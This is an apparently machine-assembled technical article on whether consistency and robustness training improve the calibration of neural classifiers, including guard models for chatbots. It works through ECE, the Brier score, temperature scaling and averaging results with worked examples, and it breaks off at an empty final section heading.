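# Robustness training and the calibration of neural classifiers: whether consistency and calibration improve together

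## Consistency, robustness and calibration, and how each is measured

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, and a neural classifier also gives each decision a score between 0 and 1. A safety classifier scores text or images as safe or unsafe. A guard model is a safety classifier that developers build from a language model to check a chatbot's prompts or answers. Its users need the scores to be consistent and calibrated. Scores are consistent if they stay the same when the input changes only in ways that should not matter, such as a rewording. They are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the texts with a score of 0.8 for "safe" are safe. Engineers have methods for improving either property, but it is less clear whether a method that improves one tends to improve the other.

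*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) gives the example of a guard model that scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." at 0.98 for safety and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." at 0.41. Both are polite refusals, so the model is inconsistent. The two scores don't show whether it is calibrated, because calibration is a property of many predictions taken together. Checking whether 98% of the texts it scores at 0.98 are safe, or only 80%, requires labelled data.

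### Logit, score, confidence and threshold

The last layer of a network produces an unbounded number for each class, the logit. With two classes a single logit $z$ is enough, and the sigmoid function turns it into a probability score:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A score of 0.98 corresponds to a logit of 3.89, a score of 0.41 to a logit of −0.36, and a score of 0.5 to a logit of zero. With more than two classes, the softmax function converts logits to scores by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials.

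A threshold turns the score into a decision. Pinneri and Louizos use 0.5, though an operator who worries more about missed harm than false alarms can set a higher threshold. Confidence is the probability of the predicted class, so a text with a safety score of 0.41 is labelled "unsafe" with a confidence of 0.59. Score and confidence therefore differ for texts labelled unsafe, which affects how one measures calibration.

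### Three kinds of change to an input

Robustness is a stricter requirement than consistency. A robust classifier's predictions stay correct when the input is perturbed, corrupted or attacked, whereas a consistent classifier may give the same wrong answer throughout. Whether a classifier is robust or consistent also depends on how the input changes.

Adversarial attacks use worst-case perturbations. In their corrigendum to *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) count a prediction as an error if any point within a fixed distance of the input gets the wrong label, however rare such points may be.

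Tests of robustness to natural corruption and shift average accuracy over images and do not search for the worst point. ImageNet-C, one of the tests used in *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025), applies 19 corruptions, such as fog, motion blur and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity to photographs from ImageNet, a benchmark with a thousand classes. ImageNet-V2 tests shift with 10,000 new photographs that its makers collected by ImageNet's original protocol. ImageNet-A is closer to worst-case testing because its makers selected its 7,500 natural images for misleading a particular network.

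For text, consistency can be tested with paraphrase sets, each containing a text and rewordings that keep its meaning. A person or a language model has to judge whether the meaning is kept, and mistakes in that judgment make the test less accurate. The usual measure is the label flip rate, the share of original texts for which at least one paraphrase gets the opposite label. Because this measure takes the worst case over a small sample, adding paraphrases to each set can raise the rate but never lower it. The rate also depends on the classification threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a fall in score from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a flip, but a fall from 0.98 to 0.55 does not. Reporting the variance of the scores alongside the flip rate captures changes that don't cross the threshold.

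### Two ways to train for robustness

Adversarial training puts the worst case into the training objective. In the general form that Bao and colleagues give, the developer looks for the classifier $f$ that solves

$$\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)}\Big[\max_{\tilde{X}\in\,\mathcal{U}(X)} \ell(Y,\tilde{X},f)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{U}(X)$ is the set of permitted changes to the input $X$, and the loss $\ell$ measures how badly the prediction fits the true label $Y$. Training alternates between two steps. The inner step searches the permitted set for the version of a training example on which the current model does worst. The outer step adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss on that version, with the original label still attached. For deep networks neither step has an exact solution in practice, so a model trained in this way is robust only to the extent that the search found the dangerous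 inputs.

A consistency loss penalises differences between the predictions for variants of one input. The idea comes from self-supervised learning, where the variants may be crops of an image or sentences with a few words replaced. For a set of $n$ paraphrases with scores $p_1,\dots,p_n$, Pinneri and Louizos compute one target $\hat{p}$ from the set and minimise the average distance to it, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i |p_i-\hat{p}|$. If the target is the mean, the scores 0.98 and 0.41 have a target of 0.695 and a loss of 0.285. The method has the practical advantage of needing no human labels, but without them a consistency loss on its own can be zero even when every score is wrong. For example, a safe text and its paraphrases could all score 0.1. Adversarial training penalises such errors because it compares the prediction for each changed input with the correct label.

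### Calibration and the reliability diagram

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration by the condition

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y}=Y \mid \hat{P}=p)=p \quad \text{for all } p\in[0,1]$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Of a hundred predictions at confidence 0.8, eighty should be right. Confidence above accuracy is overconfidence, and confidence below accuracy is underconfidence. The condition constrains groups of predictions and leaves each single one free. A model that gives a confidence of 0.7 every time and is right 70% of the time satisfies it perfectly, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out.

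In learning theory, "consistent" and "calibrated" also describe loss functions. A substitute loss is consistent if minimising it also minimises the error of interest, and calibrated if this holds at each input. Bao and colleagues use the words in this sense, which is separate from whether a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy.

A reliability diagram shows how well a model is calibrated. It groups predictions into bins of similar confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, an overconfident model's below it, and an underconfident model's above it. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only a few predictions.

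### Expected calibration error by hand

The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. It weights each bin's gap by the share of predictions in the bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $n$ is the number of predictions, $B_m$ is the set of them in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. Take ten invented predictions of a two-class model, with a cross beside the wrong ones:

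| Bin | Confidences | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.55, 0.60, 0.60 ×, 0.65 | 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 to 1.00 | 0.85, 0.85 ×, 0.90, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95 × | 0.90 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 0.23 |

The lower bin holds 40% of the predictions and contributes 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06. The upper bin contributes 0.6 × 0.233 = 0.14. The ECE is the sum, 0.20. The classifier is underconfident in the lower bin and overconfident in the upper.

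Merging the two bins gives an average confidence of 0.78 and an accuracy of 0.70. The ECE drops to 0.08, although no prediction has changed, because the opposite errors partly cancel. Such cancellation can happen inside any bin, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes. Narrower bins reduce it but hold fewer cases each, so their accuracies are noisier. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found in simulations that bins with equal numbers of predictions give less biased estimates than bins of equal width. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) measured the ECE of the language model GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and found that going from 10 bins to 20 changed the ECE by up to about 13% of its value. The model's stated confidences cluster on a few values such as 95 and 100, so a small shift in a bin's edge moves many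 answers into a different bin.

A small test set can also make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated, because ECE adds up absolute gaps and so counts chance deviations in either direction as error. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model makes ten predictions at confidence 0.9. The expected gap between its accuracy on those ten and 0.9 is about 0.07, but with a thousand predictions it is under 0.01. Better estimators help, but *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) reports that without assumptions about the data, no method can reliably estimate the squared form of the error.

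ECE also depends on accuracy, which is its most important weakness for judging robustness training. A classifier that assigns confidence 1 to every prediction has an ECE equal to its error rate. If training raises its accuracy from 80% to 90%, its ECE halves from 0.20 to 0.10, even though its confidence is as uninformative as before. Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data, where the two datasets with an ECE below 1% also had very low error, 1.98% and 2.97%. A fall in ECE after training is therefore weak evidence that confidence has improved unless the change in accuracy is also known.

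With only two classes, ECE can be computed either on the confidence in each decision or on the score for one class. Many authors do the latter, binning the score and comparing it with the share of cases that belong to that class, as *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes. Suppose a safety classifier scores half its texts at 0.9, of which 80% are safe, and the other half at 0.1, of which none are. Every decision has a confidence of 0.9, and 90% of the decisions are right, so the ECE on confidence is zero, even though one in five of the texts that pass as safe is unsafe and the score implies one in ten. The ECE on the safety score is 0.10, which reflects this miscalibration.

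### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score is the average squared difference between predicted probability and outcome:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

with $y_i$ equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and no bins are necessary. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, gives the standard breakdown of such scores as reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability is the calibration part, the average squared gap between probability and observed frequency. Resolution is the extent to which the scores separate cases with different outcome rates. Uncertainty belongs to the data alone and is largest when both outcomes are equally common.

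Replacing each of the ten confidences above with its bin's average, 0.60 or 0.90, gives a Brier score of 0.25. Reliability is 0.042, resolution is 0.002 and uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A model that always gave 0.70 would score better, with an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.21, but its resolution would be zero, so nobody could use its confidence to tell a doubtful prediction from a sound one. Lane observes that the breakdown is informative only when several predictions share the same probability. A network's continuous scores seldom do, so in practice the breakdown also needs some grouping. The undivided score avoids this problem, but when it falls, one cannot tell from the total whether calibration or resolution improved.

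### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair for miscalibration leaves the network alone and adjusts its output. Temperature scaling divides the logits by one positive number $T$ before the sigmoid or softmax:

$$q=\sigma(z/T)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and $q$ the new score. The developer chooses $T$ on held-out labelled data so as to maximise the probability that the model gives to the correct labels. A $T$ above 1 pulls scores toward the middle, and a $T$ below 1 pushes them outward. With $T=2$, the logit 3.89 becomes 1.95 and the score 0.98 becomes 0.875, while 0.41 becomes 0.45; both texts keep their labels at a threshold of 0.5. On a 110-layer network that sorts small images into a hundred classes, Guo and colleagues brought the ECE down from 16.53% to 1.26% with this one number.

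Researchers also use temperature scaling when comparing models. Models differ in their overall level of confidence, which can mask other trends. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) treats this level as a confounder and removes it by rescaling each model before comparing them. However, $T$ is fitted to a particular dataset and may not suit other data. Hekler and colleagues found that on heavily corrupted images, temperature scaling left one recent network, EVA, with a larger ECE than it had without scaling.

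### Whether current networks are overconfident

Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that image networks of the time were overconfident, and that deeper and wider networks tended to have lower classification error but higher ECE. Their plausible explanation was that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its training loss by raising its confidence, and this extra confidence does not carry over to new images.

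Newer image classifiers show a different pattern, at least on ImageNet. Hekler and colleagues compared three older architectures with three newer ones and found the newer ones underconfident. ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, reached 86.2% accuracy with an ECE of 0.094, against 81.8% and 0.038 for the older Vision Transformer. Temperature scaling cut these ECEs to 0.016 and 0.021 respectively. As corruption grew more severe, both accuracy and ECE fell in the newer models. Corruption raises confidence relative to accuracy, which offset these models' initial underconfidence, so a lower ECE under corruption can result from two errors cancelling. On corrupted images of skin lesions, ECE followed the older pattern and rose with classification error. The study did not isolate the cause of the underconfidence.

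Guard models are built from language models, which still tend to be overconfident after instruction tuning. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open-weight models on MMLU before and after tuning. Tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points, but it also raised ECE by 13.1 points and worsened the Brier score in every model. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that overconfidence was greatest on hard tasks and that models were underconfident on the easiest ones. These results are a reason to measure a guard model's calibration, but they can't be used to estimate it, because judging safety differs from answering exam questions and further training on safety labels may change the scores. Developers seldom publish calibration results.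 Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

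## Whether one property implies the other in theory

Neither property implies the other, and two small invented models are enough to prove it.

### Two counterexamples

If a safety classifier labels every text "safe" with a confidence of 0.99, rewording a text never changes its output, so its label flip rate and score variance are both zero. If 70% of the texts are safe, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.29, which is also its ECE. A classifier can also be consistent but poorly calibrated without ignoring its input. If it gives all wordings of a meaning the same label with a confidence of 0.99, and the label is right for 70% of meanings, all three figures are the same.

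For the converse, suppose that half of all meanings are unsafe and that each meaning has ten equally common wordings. A surface cue, such as a slang word, appears in eight of the ten wordings of every unsafe meaning and in two of the ten wordings of every safe one. The model's score is the probability that a text is unsafe, and it depends only on the cue: 0.8 with it and 0.2 without it. Among texts with the cue, the share that is unsafe is

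$$\frac{0.5\times 0.8}{0.5\times 0.8+0.5\times 0.2}=0.8$$

and the same calculation gives 0.2 for texts without the cue. The model is perfectly calibrated. But every meaning has wordings on both sides of the 0.5 threshold, so on full sets of ten the label flip rate is 100%.

The cue model works because calibration does not depend on which feature of the text the score uses. Let $T(X)$ be any feature of a text $X$, and let the score be the true frequency of unsafe texts among texts with the same value of $T$, $f(X)=\mathbb{P}(Y=1\mid T(X))$. This score is calibrated whether $T$ is the meaning of the text, the presence of a slang word or the number of commas. It is also consistent if $T$ depends only on the meaning. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) describes two models that are calibrated on any data. One predicts the overall class frequency for every input, and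 the other predicts the true class probabilities given the whole input. If the meaning determines the label, both are also consistent. The cue model, like any real classifier, lies between these extremes, where a model can have one property without the other.

### Averaging and the Brier score

A weaker connection could still exist if consistency training makes the scores in a paraphrase set agree by moving them to their average. Let the set have scores $p_1,\dots,p_n$ with mean $\bar p$, and let all its texts have the same true label $y$, which is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. Each error splits into two pieces, $p_i-y=(p_i-\bar p)+(\bar p-y)$. Squaring this and averaging over the set produces a cross term, $2(\bar p-y)$ times the average of $p_i-\bar p$, which is zero because deviations from a mean cancel. What remains is

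$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y)^2=(\bar p-y)^2+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-\bar p)^2$$

The left side is the Brier score of the set. The first term on the right is the Brier score when every wording is given the mean score, and the second is the variance within the set. Averaging therefore lowers the Brier score by exactly this variance, whichever label is true, so the score stays the same only when the set's scores already agree.

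A related result comes from the theory of data augmentation, the practice of training on altered copies of each example. An orbit is the set of variants that a family of transformations, such as rotations, produces from one input. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (2019) describes orbit averaging, which gives every variant in an orbit the same value and so makes a model perfectly consistent. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) splits the variance of a model's estimated loss into a part within orbits and a part across them, and averaging removes the part within orbits. This result requires the transformations to leave the data distribution unchanged.

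The fall in the Brier score from averaging does not imply that calibration improves. Averaging leaves the uncertainty term of the score unchanged, so the fall must come from reliability minus resolution. The reliability term, which is higher when calibration is worse, can therefore rise as long as resolution rises more.

### Averaging a calibrated model and an overconfident one

This happens with the cue model. An unsafe meaning has eight wordings at 0.8 and two at 0.2, so its mean is 0.68. A safe meaning has a mean of 0.32. If every wording receives the mean of its set, accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 rises from 80% to 100%. The Brier score falls from 0.16 to 0.1024, a drop equal to the within-set variance of 0.0576. But the model's confidence in each label is only 0.68 although every label is right, so its ECE rises from 0 to 0.32, all of it underconfidence.

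Averaging can instead lower the ECE of an overconfident model. Suppose a model's scores are always 0.99 or 0.01. It labels 70% of meanings correctly in eight of their ten wordings, and the other 30% correctly in only two of ten. Its accuracy is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%, and its ECE is 0.99 − 0.62 = 0.37. Averaging the scores over each meaning's ten wordings gives the correct label a score of 0.794 in the first group and 0.206 in the second. Every decision then has a confidence of 0.794, and 70% of the decisions are right, so the ECE falls to 0.094.

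The table also lists the components of the Brier score, assuming that half of the meanings are unsafe and that errors are equally common for both labels. The uncertainty component is then 0.25 in every row.

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE | Brier score | Reliability | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue model | 80% | 0.80 | 0 | 0.160 | 0 | 0.090 |
| Cue model, averaged | 100% | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.102 | 0.102 | 0.250 |
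| Overconfident model | 62% | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.373 | 0.137 | 0.014 |
| Overconfident model, averaged | 70% | 0.794 | 0.094 | 0.219 | 0.009 | 0.040 |

Averaging lowered confidence and raised accuracy in both models. These changes narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy when a model is overconfident, but widen it when confidence already matches accuracy. In the overconfident model, ECE fell by 0.276, of which 0.196 came from lower confidence and 0.08 from higher accuracy.

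The models also differ in their pattern of errors, so the comparison does not yet isolate the effect of the starting confidence. We can isolate it by keeping the overconfident model's errors and replacing its scores of 0.99 and 0.01 with $c$ and $1-c$. The ECE is then $|c-0.62|$ before averaging and $|0.6c-0.5|$ afterwards. A model that starts calibrated, at $c=0.62$, ends with an ECE of 0.128. At $c=0.70$, the ECE is 0.08 both before and after. Averaging improves calibration above this value and worsens it below. It therefore also harms a slightly overconfident model, with $c$ between 0.62 and 0.70, because it leaves the model more underconfident than it was overconfident.

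Consistency training should therefore help calibration when the model starts overconfident, and can harm it when the model starts calibrated. Pinneri and Louizos report that ECE fell by up to 40% for guard models, which would fit this prediction if their models started out overconfident.

Temperature scaling can repair much of the harm. With $T=0.2$, the averaged cue model's scores of 0.68 and 0.32 become 0.977 and 0.023, which cuts its ECE from 0.32 to 0.023. Temperature scaling can also match the effect of averaging on ECE. A $T$ of about 9.4 turns the overconfident model's 0.99 into 0.62 and brings its ECE to zero, although every label flip remains. If consistency training reduces ECE, one should therefore ask how much of the reduction could have been achieved by temperature scaling alone, which fits only one parameter.

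### Averages of calibrated forecasts

Statisticians found the same effect when combining forecasts from several experts or models. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) report in *Combining probability forecasts* that a weighted average of distinct, calibrated probability forecasts is never itself calibrated. The average also lacks sharpness, meaning that its probabilities stay too close to the middle. Ranjan and Gneiting conclude that it needs recalibration and propose doing this with a fitted curve. Their result applies to a set of paraphrases if one treats each wording as a separate forecaster of the same event.

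This is because a calibrated forecast is less confident when its information is partial. Several forecasts together rest on more information, but averaging them does not raise the confidence to match. In the cue example, 0.8 is the right score for a single wording with the cue, because one wording is weak evidence about the meaning. All ten wordings together are conclusive, since only unsafe meanings have the cue in eight of their ten wordings. Yet the mean score is 0.68, which is less confident than the score of a single wording with the cue.

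Later work extended the result beyond yes-or-no events and measured the size of the effect. In *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024), the underconfidence of the average equals twice the expected disagreement among the forecasts. However, an average can be better calibrated than its components when these tend to be overconfident, according to a 2004 proof by Hora cited in *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) uses similar reasoning to explain why averaging works in practice when forecasts are too narrow.

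Wu and Gales prove a version for ensembles, which are groups of networks whose predictions are averaged. An ensemble's confidence in its label cannot exceed the average confidence of its members in their own labels, because some members may favour a different label. So if average confidence equals average accuracy both for the members and for the ensemble, the ensemble cannot be more accurate than its members are on average. The same argument applies when a model's predictions are averaged over paraphrases. If the model starts calibrated and averaging raises its accuracy, the averaged model must be underconfident by at least the gain in accuracy. The averaged cue model satisfies this bound, with an accuracy gain of 0.20 and an ECE of 0.32.

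A more precise account covers models that start miscalibrated. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, define a signed measure for two classes, the deviation from calibration:

$$\mathrm{DC}(p)=\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-p)^2-p(1-p)\big]$$

The first term is the Brier score, and the second is the Brier score that one would expect if the probabilities were right. DC is zero for a calibrated model, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. With equal weights, their equation for an average reduces to

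$$\mathrm{DC}(\bar p)=\mathrm{DC}(p)-2V$$

where $V$ is the average variance within sets. For the cue model, DC moves from 0 to −0.115, and for the overconfident model from 0.363 to 0.055. Averaging thus always pushes in the direction of underconfidence, and it pushes harder the less consistent the model was.

Even so, averaging an overconfident model's scores across the wordings of each meaning does not always lower its ECE. Suppose that a model with scores of 0.99 and 0.01 labels half of all meanings correctly in every wording and the other half correctly in four wordings out of ten. Its accuracy is 70% and its ECE is 0.29. Averaging gives every meaning in the second half the wrong label, so accuracy drops to 50% and the ECE rises slightly to 0.304. DC still falls, from 0.284 to 0.054, because the wrong decisions now have a confidence of only 0.598 and DC gives little weight to decisions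 near 0.5. The prediction therefore describes a tendency, which fails when many meanings get the wrong label in most of their wordings.

Experiments on image classifiers show that averaging also lowers confidence in real networks. Rahaman and Thiery trained 30 networks on each of three small sets of images, and on all three the averaged predictions were less confident than those of single networks. This improved calibration only where the single networks were overconfident. Networks trained with mixup, a method that blends pairs of images and their labels, are typically underconfident, and averaging made their calibration worse. In one test on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in a hundred classes, the ECE rose from 0.049 for single models to 0.091 for the average. Wu and Gales also found that averaging calibrated networks on CIFAR-100 produced underconfident ensembles. When they combined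 four different architectures after calibrating each, the ECE was 0.022, and recalibrating the combination reduced it to 0.012. This effect is much smaller than the one in the cue example. Both experiments vary the network and keep the input fixed, whereas paraphrasing varies the input, so the results support the direction of the effect but can't be used to estimate its size for text.

### What the prediction assumes

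The calculations above replace scores with exact means. Training instead adjusts weights that all paraphrase sets share, so a change that brings the scores in one set closer together also moves the scores in others. Pinneri and Louizos found that training on mean targets pushed safety scores upward and lowered accuracy on a safety benchmark. Exact averaging leaves the overall mean score unchanged, so this upward shift must come from training, and it can change calibration in ways that the identity does not cover.

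The results depend on the target. With the median, the overconfident model's confidence stays at 0.99 while its accuracy still rises to 70%, so its ECE falls only from 0.37 to 0.29, compared with 0.094 with the mean. The cue model's ECE rises to 0.20 with the median and 0.32 with the mean. The median also doesn't guarantee a lower Brier score, because when most wordings in a set get the wrong label, it moves the rest to the wrong label too. Pinneri and Louizos prefer a target that depends on the skew of the scores and can lie at the 25th, 40th or 75th percentile. Neither the identity nor the forecasting results apply directly to such a target.

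The derivation also requires every text in a set to have the same true label $y$, since otherwise the cross term does not vanish. Paraphrasing sometimes breaks this condition. Suppose that two of ten rewordings of an unsafe text have lost the unsafe content, and that a good classifier scores the eight unsafe versions at 0.9 and the two harmless ones at 0.1. Its Brier score is 0.01. Averaging gives all ten a score of 0.74, which raises the Brier score to 0.164 and lowers accuracy from 100% to 80%. If all sets are like this one, the ECE falls from 0.10 to 0.06, so ECE alone would wrongly indicate an improvement.

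Berman, Ginesin and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions*, for networks whose architecture forces them to give every variant of an input the same output. If the true labels differ among those variants, the network must be wrong on at least the minority, which limits its accuracy. Any confidence above that limit is overconfidence. In their experiments, a mismatch between the symmetry of the network and that of the data could increase calibration error. They also derive upper bounds on ECE, but these become trivial when the labels agree across the variants of every input, so their theory does not guarantee calibration even when consistency is complete and correct.

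### Calibration on several domains at once

The strongest formal argument for a connection starts from calibration, and it requires more than the ordinary definition does. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, consider data from several domains, such as different hospitals, and ask for calibration in each one separately:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid f(X)=\alpha,\ \text{domain}=e]=\alpha \quad\text{for every score } \alpha \text{ and every domain } e$$

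Suppose a classifier gives each patient in a group a 0.9 probability of illness, and 85% of them are ill in one hospital and 95% in another. The classifier may be calibrated for the two hospitals together, but the difference suggests that it relies on a feature whose link with illness varies between hospitals, such as the marks technicians leave on X-rays. Wald and colleagues call such a feature spurious.

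Their first result concerns invariance, which here means that a given score corresponds to the same outcome frequency in every domain. Calibration in every domain implies invariance, since all the frequencies then equal the score. Conversely, a single recalibration function can make an invariant classifier calibrated in every domain without raising its mean squared error in any of them. Invariance in this sense differs from consistency, which concerns whether inputs with the same meaning receive the same score.

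A second result closes the gap under stronger conditions. In its classification form, the theorem assumes that:

- the classifier is linear, apart from a final function such as the sigmoid;
- the features follow a Gaussian distribution for each label;
- the share of each label is the same in every domain;
- some features relate to the label in the same way everywhere, while the spurious ones change their means and correlations between domains;
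- the number of training domains is more than twice the number of spurious features, and the domains differ enough from one another to be "in general position", which all but a vanishing fraction of possible combinations do.

A classifier that is calibrated in every training domain must then give zero weight to every spurious feature. Changing only those features does not change its score, so it is perfectly consistent with respect to them. It also stays calibrated in any new domain of the same kind.

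The cue example shows why calibration on one pooled dataset does not meet these conditions. Suppose that the original data come from website A, and that on website B, which is equally large, the cue appears in six of ten unsafe wordings and four of ten safe ones. In the pooled data, 70% of texts with the cue are unsafe, so a model that scores texts 0.7 with the cue and 0.3 without it has an ECE of zero. However, 80% of the texts scored 0.7 are unsafe on A, and only 60% on B. The ECE is 0.10 on each site, but the errors have opposite signs and cancel in the pooled data. A model that uses only the cue can be calibrated on both sites only if it gives every text a score of 0.5.

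That constant score is useless, so calibration in every domain must be paired with an accuracy requirement. Wald and colleagues examine a similar case with one stable feature and one spurious feature. A training penalty for miscalibration in each domain leaves two solutions, the trivial constant and the best classifier that ignores the spurious feature. Training favours the second because its ordinary loss is lower.

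Splitting a test set into parts is not sufficient either, because the link between the cue and the label has to vary across the parts. If one divides the texts of website A by whether they contain the cue, 80% of those with it are unsafe and 20% of those without it. The original cue model gives these two groups scores of 0.8 and 0.2, so it is calibrated on both and passes the test while relying entirely on the cue. The split breaks the condition that the share of unsafe texts is the same everywhere. Rewriting every text both with and without the cue would restore that condition. Half of the texts in each version would then be unsafe, and both scores would be off by 0.3.

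Wald and colleagues treat their theorem as motivation for a method rather than a justification of it, because the theorem covers only linear models and assumes unlimited data. They also tested the idea on deep networks, using tissue images from several hospitals. Penalising miscalibration in each hospital raised a standard network's accuracy at an unseen hospital from 66.7% to 75.8%. Recalibrating on the pooled data also helped in practice, raising accuracy to 71.2%, as much as recalibration designed to protect the worst hospital did. Results varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points for the original network. The experiment measured accuracy in a new domain, which is closer to robustness than to consistency under rewording.

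*Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) extends this line of work with multicalibration, which requires calibration on many overlapping groups at once. The paper gives an algorithm for regression and leaves classification to future research. No one has yet proved how many domains, or which ones, a deep text classifier must be calibrated on for calibration to imply consistency.

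## Correlations across inputs, architectures and trained models

Neither property implies the other in theory, so measurement is needed to find out whether they usually occur together in trained networks. Some studies have looked for a correlation across images within one network, while others have compared different architectures, networks trained in different ways, or one network at successive points in its training. A correlation in one of these comparisons may not hold in another. For example, easily attacked images may get badly calibrated scores even if easily attacked networks are no worse calibrated than others.

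### Easily attacked images

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, compared images within a network. For each test image $x$ they searched for the smallest perturbation $\delta$ that changes the predicted class, and used its length as the image's robustness:

$$r(x)=\min\{\|\delta\|_2 : f(x+\delta)\neq f(x)\}$$

This measure counts any change in the predicted label, whether or not the original prediction was right. A misclassified image that is hard to attack gets a high value, so $r$ is closer to consistency than to robustness.

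Qin and colleagues ranked the test images by $r$, split them into ten equal groups and compared each group's average confidence with its accuracy, using one network each for CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes), CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Confidence and accuracy both rose with robustness, and confidence exceeded accuracy in every group. The excess was generally largest among the easily attacked images, while ECE was close to zero among the most robust ones. The exception was ImageNet's least robust group, which was relatively well calibrated. They suggest this may be because the larger training set reduces overfitting.

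They explain this by distance from the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the predicted class changes. An easily attacked image lies close to the boundary, so a network should assign low confidence to its prediction, but overconfident networks often assign high confidence.

The low ECE of the robust groups partly reflects their high accuracy, since a group with 99% accuracy can be overconfident by at most 0.01, and a group with 60% accuracy by up to 0.40. The CIFAR-10 network misclassified 8.6% of its test images, few enough to fit into a single group. The ranking alone therefore doesn't show whether distance to the boundary matters among images that are equally likely to be misclassified.

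### Softer labels for easily attacked images

Qin and colleagues then used the ranking in training. Their method builds on label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence by lowering the training target for the correct class from 1 to $1-\epsilon+\epsilon/Z$, where $Z$ is the number of classes and $\epsilon$ is the degree of smoothing. With ten classes and $\epsilon=0.1$, the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others.

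The method, AR-AdaLS (adversarial robustness based adaptive label smoothing), gives each of the ten robustness groups its own target $t_r$ for the correct class. After each pass through the training data, it adjusts this target by using held-out images of similar robustness:

$$t_r \leftarrow t_r-\alpha\,(\mathrm{conf}_r-\mathrm{acc}_r)$$

If the held-out images in a group have an average confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.70, a step size $\alpha$ of 0.005 lowers the target by 0.0005. The target keeps falling while the group remains overconfident, so easily attacked images generally end up with softer labels.

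AR-AdaLS uses robustness to determine which labels to soften. It never trains on attacked images, and Qin and colleagues did not test whether the resulting networks were harder to attack, so its success is not evidence that robustness training improves calibration.

The table gives the ECE in percent. The corrupted images cover 19 kinds of damage, such as noise and blur. Their results come from a smaller network, so they cannot be compared with the other columns.

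| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 2.49 | 6.11 | 16.7 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.80 | 4.26 | not reported |
| Label smoothing | 1.07 | 2.76 | 10.1 |
| Adaptive smoothing, one group | 1.23 | 2.65 | 9.6 |
| AR-AdaLS, ten groups | 0.64 | 2.27 | 6.4 |

The last two rows give the most informative comparison because they use the same update rule and differ only in whether the images are grouped by robustness. Grouping lowered the ECE in all three columns with no significant change in accuracy. Distance to the boundary therefore helps locate miscalibration that a single smoothing level misses.

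AR-AdaLS's gain over temperature scaling is smaller. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, standard training gave an ECE of 18.2%, temperature scaling 14.0% and AR-AdaLS 13.2%, so temperature scaling, which fits a single parameter, accounted for most of the improvement. Temperature scaling doesn't change any predicted label, so it also leaves every $r(x)$ unchanged. The standard and temperature-scaled networks in the table are therefore equally robust on every image, although their ECE on CIFAR-10 differs threefold.

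### Thousands of architectures

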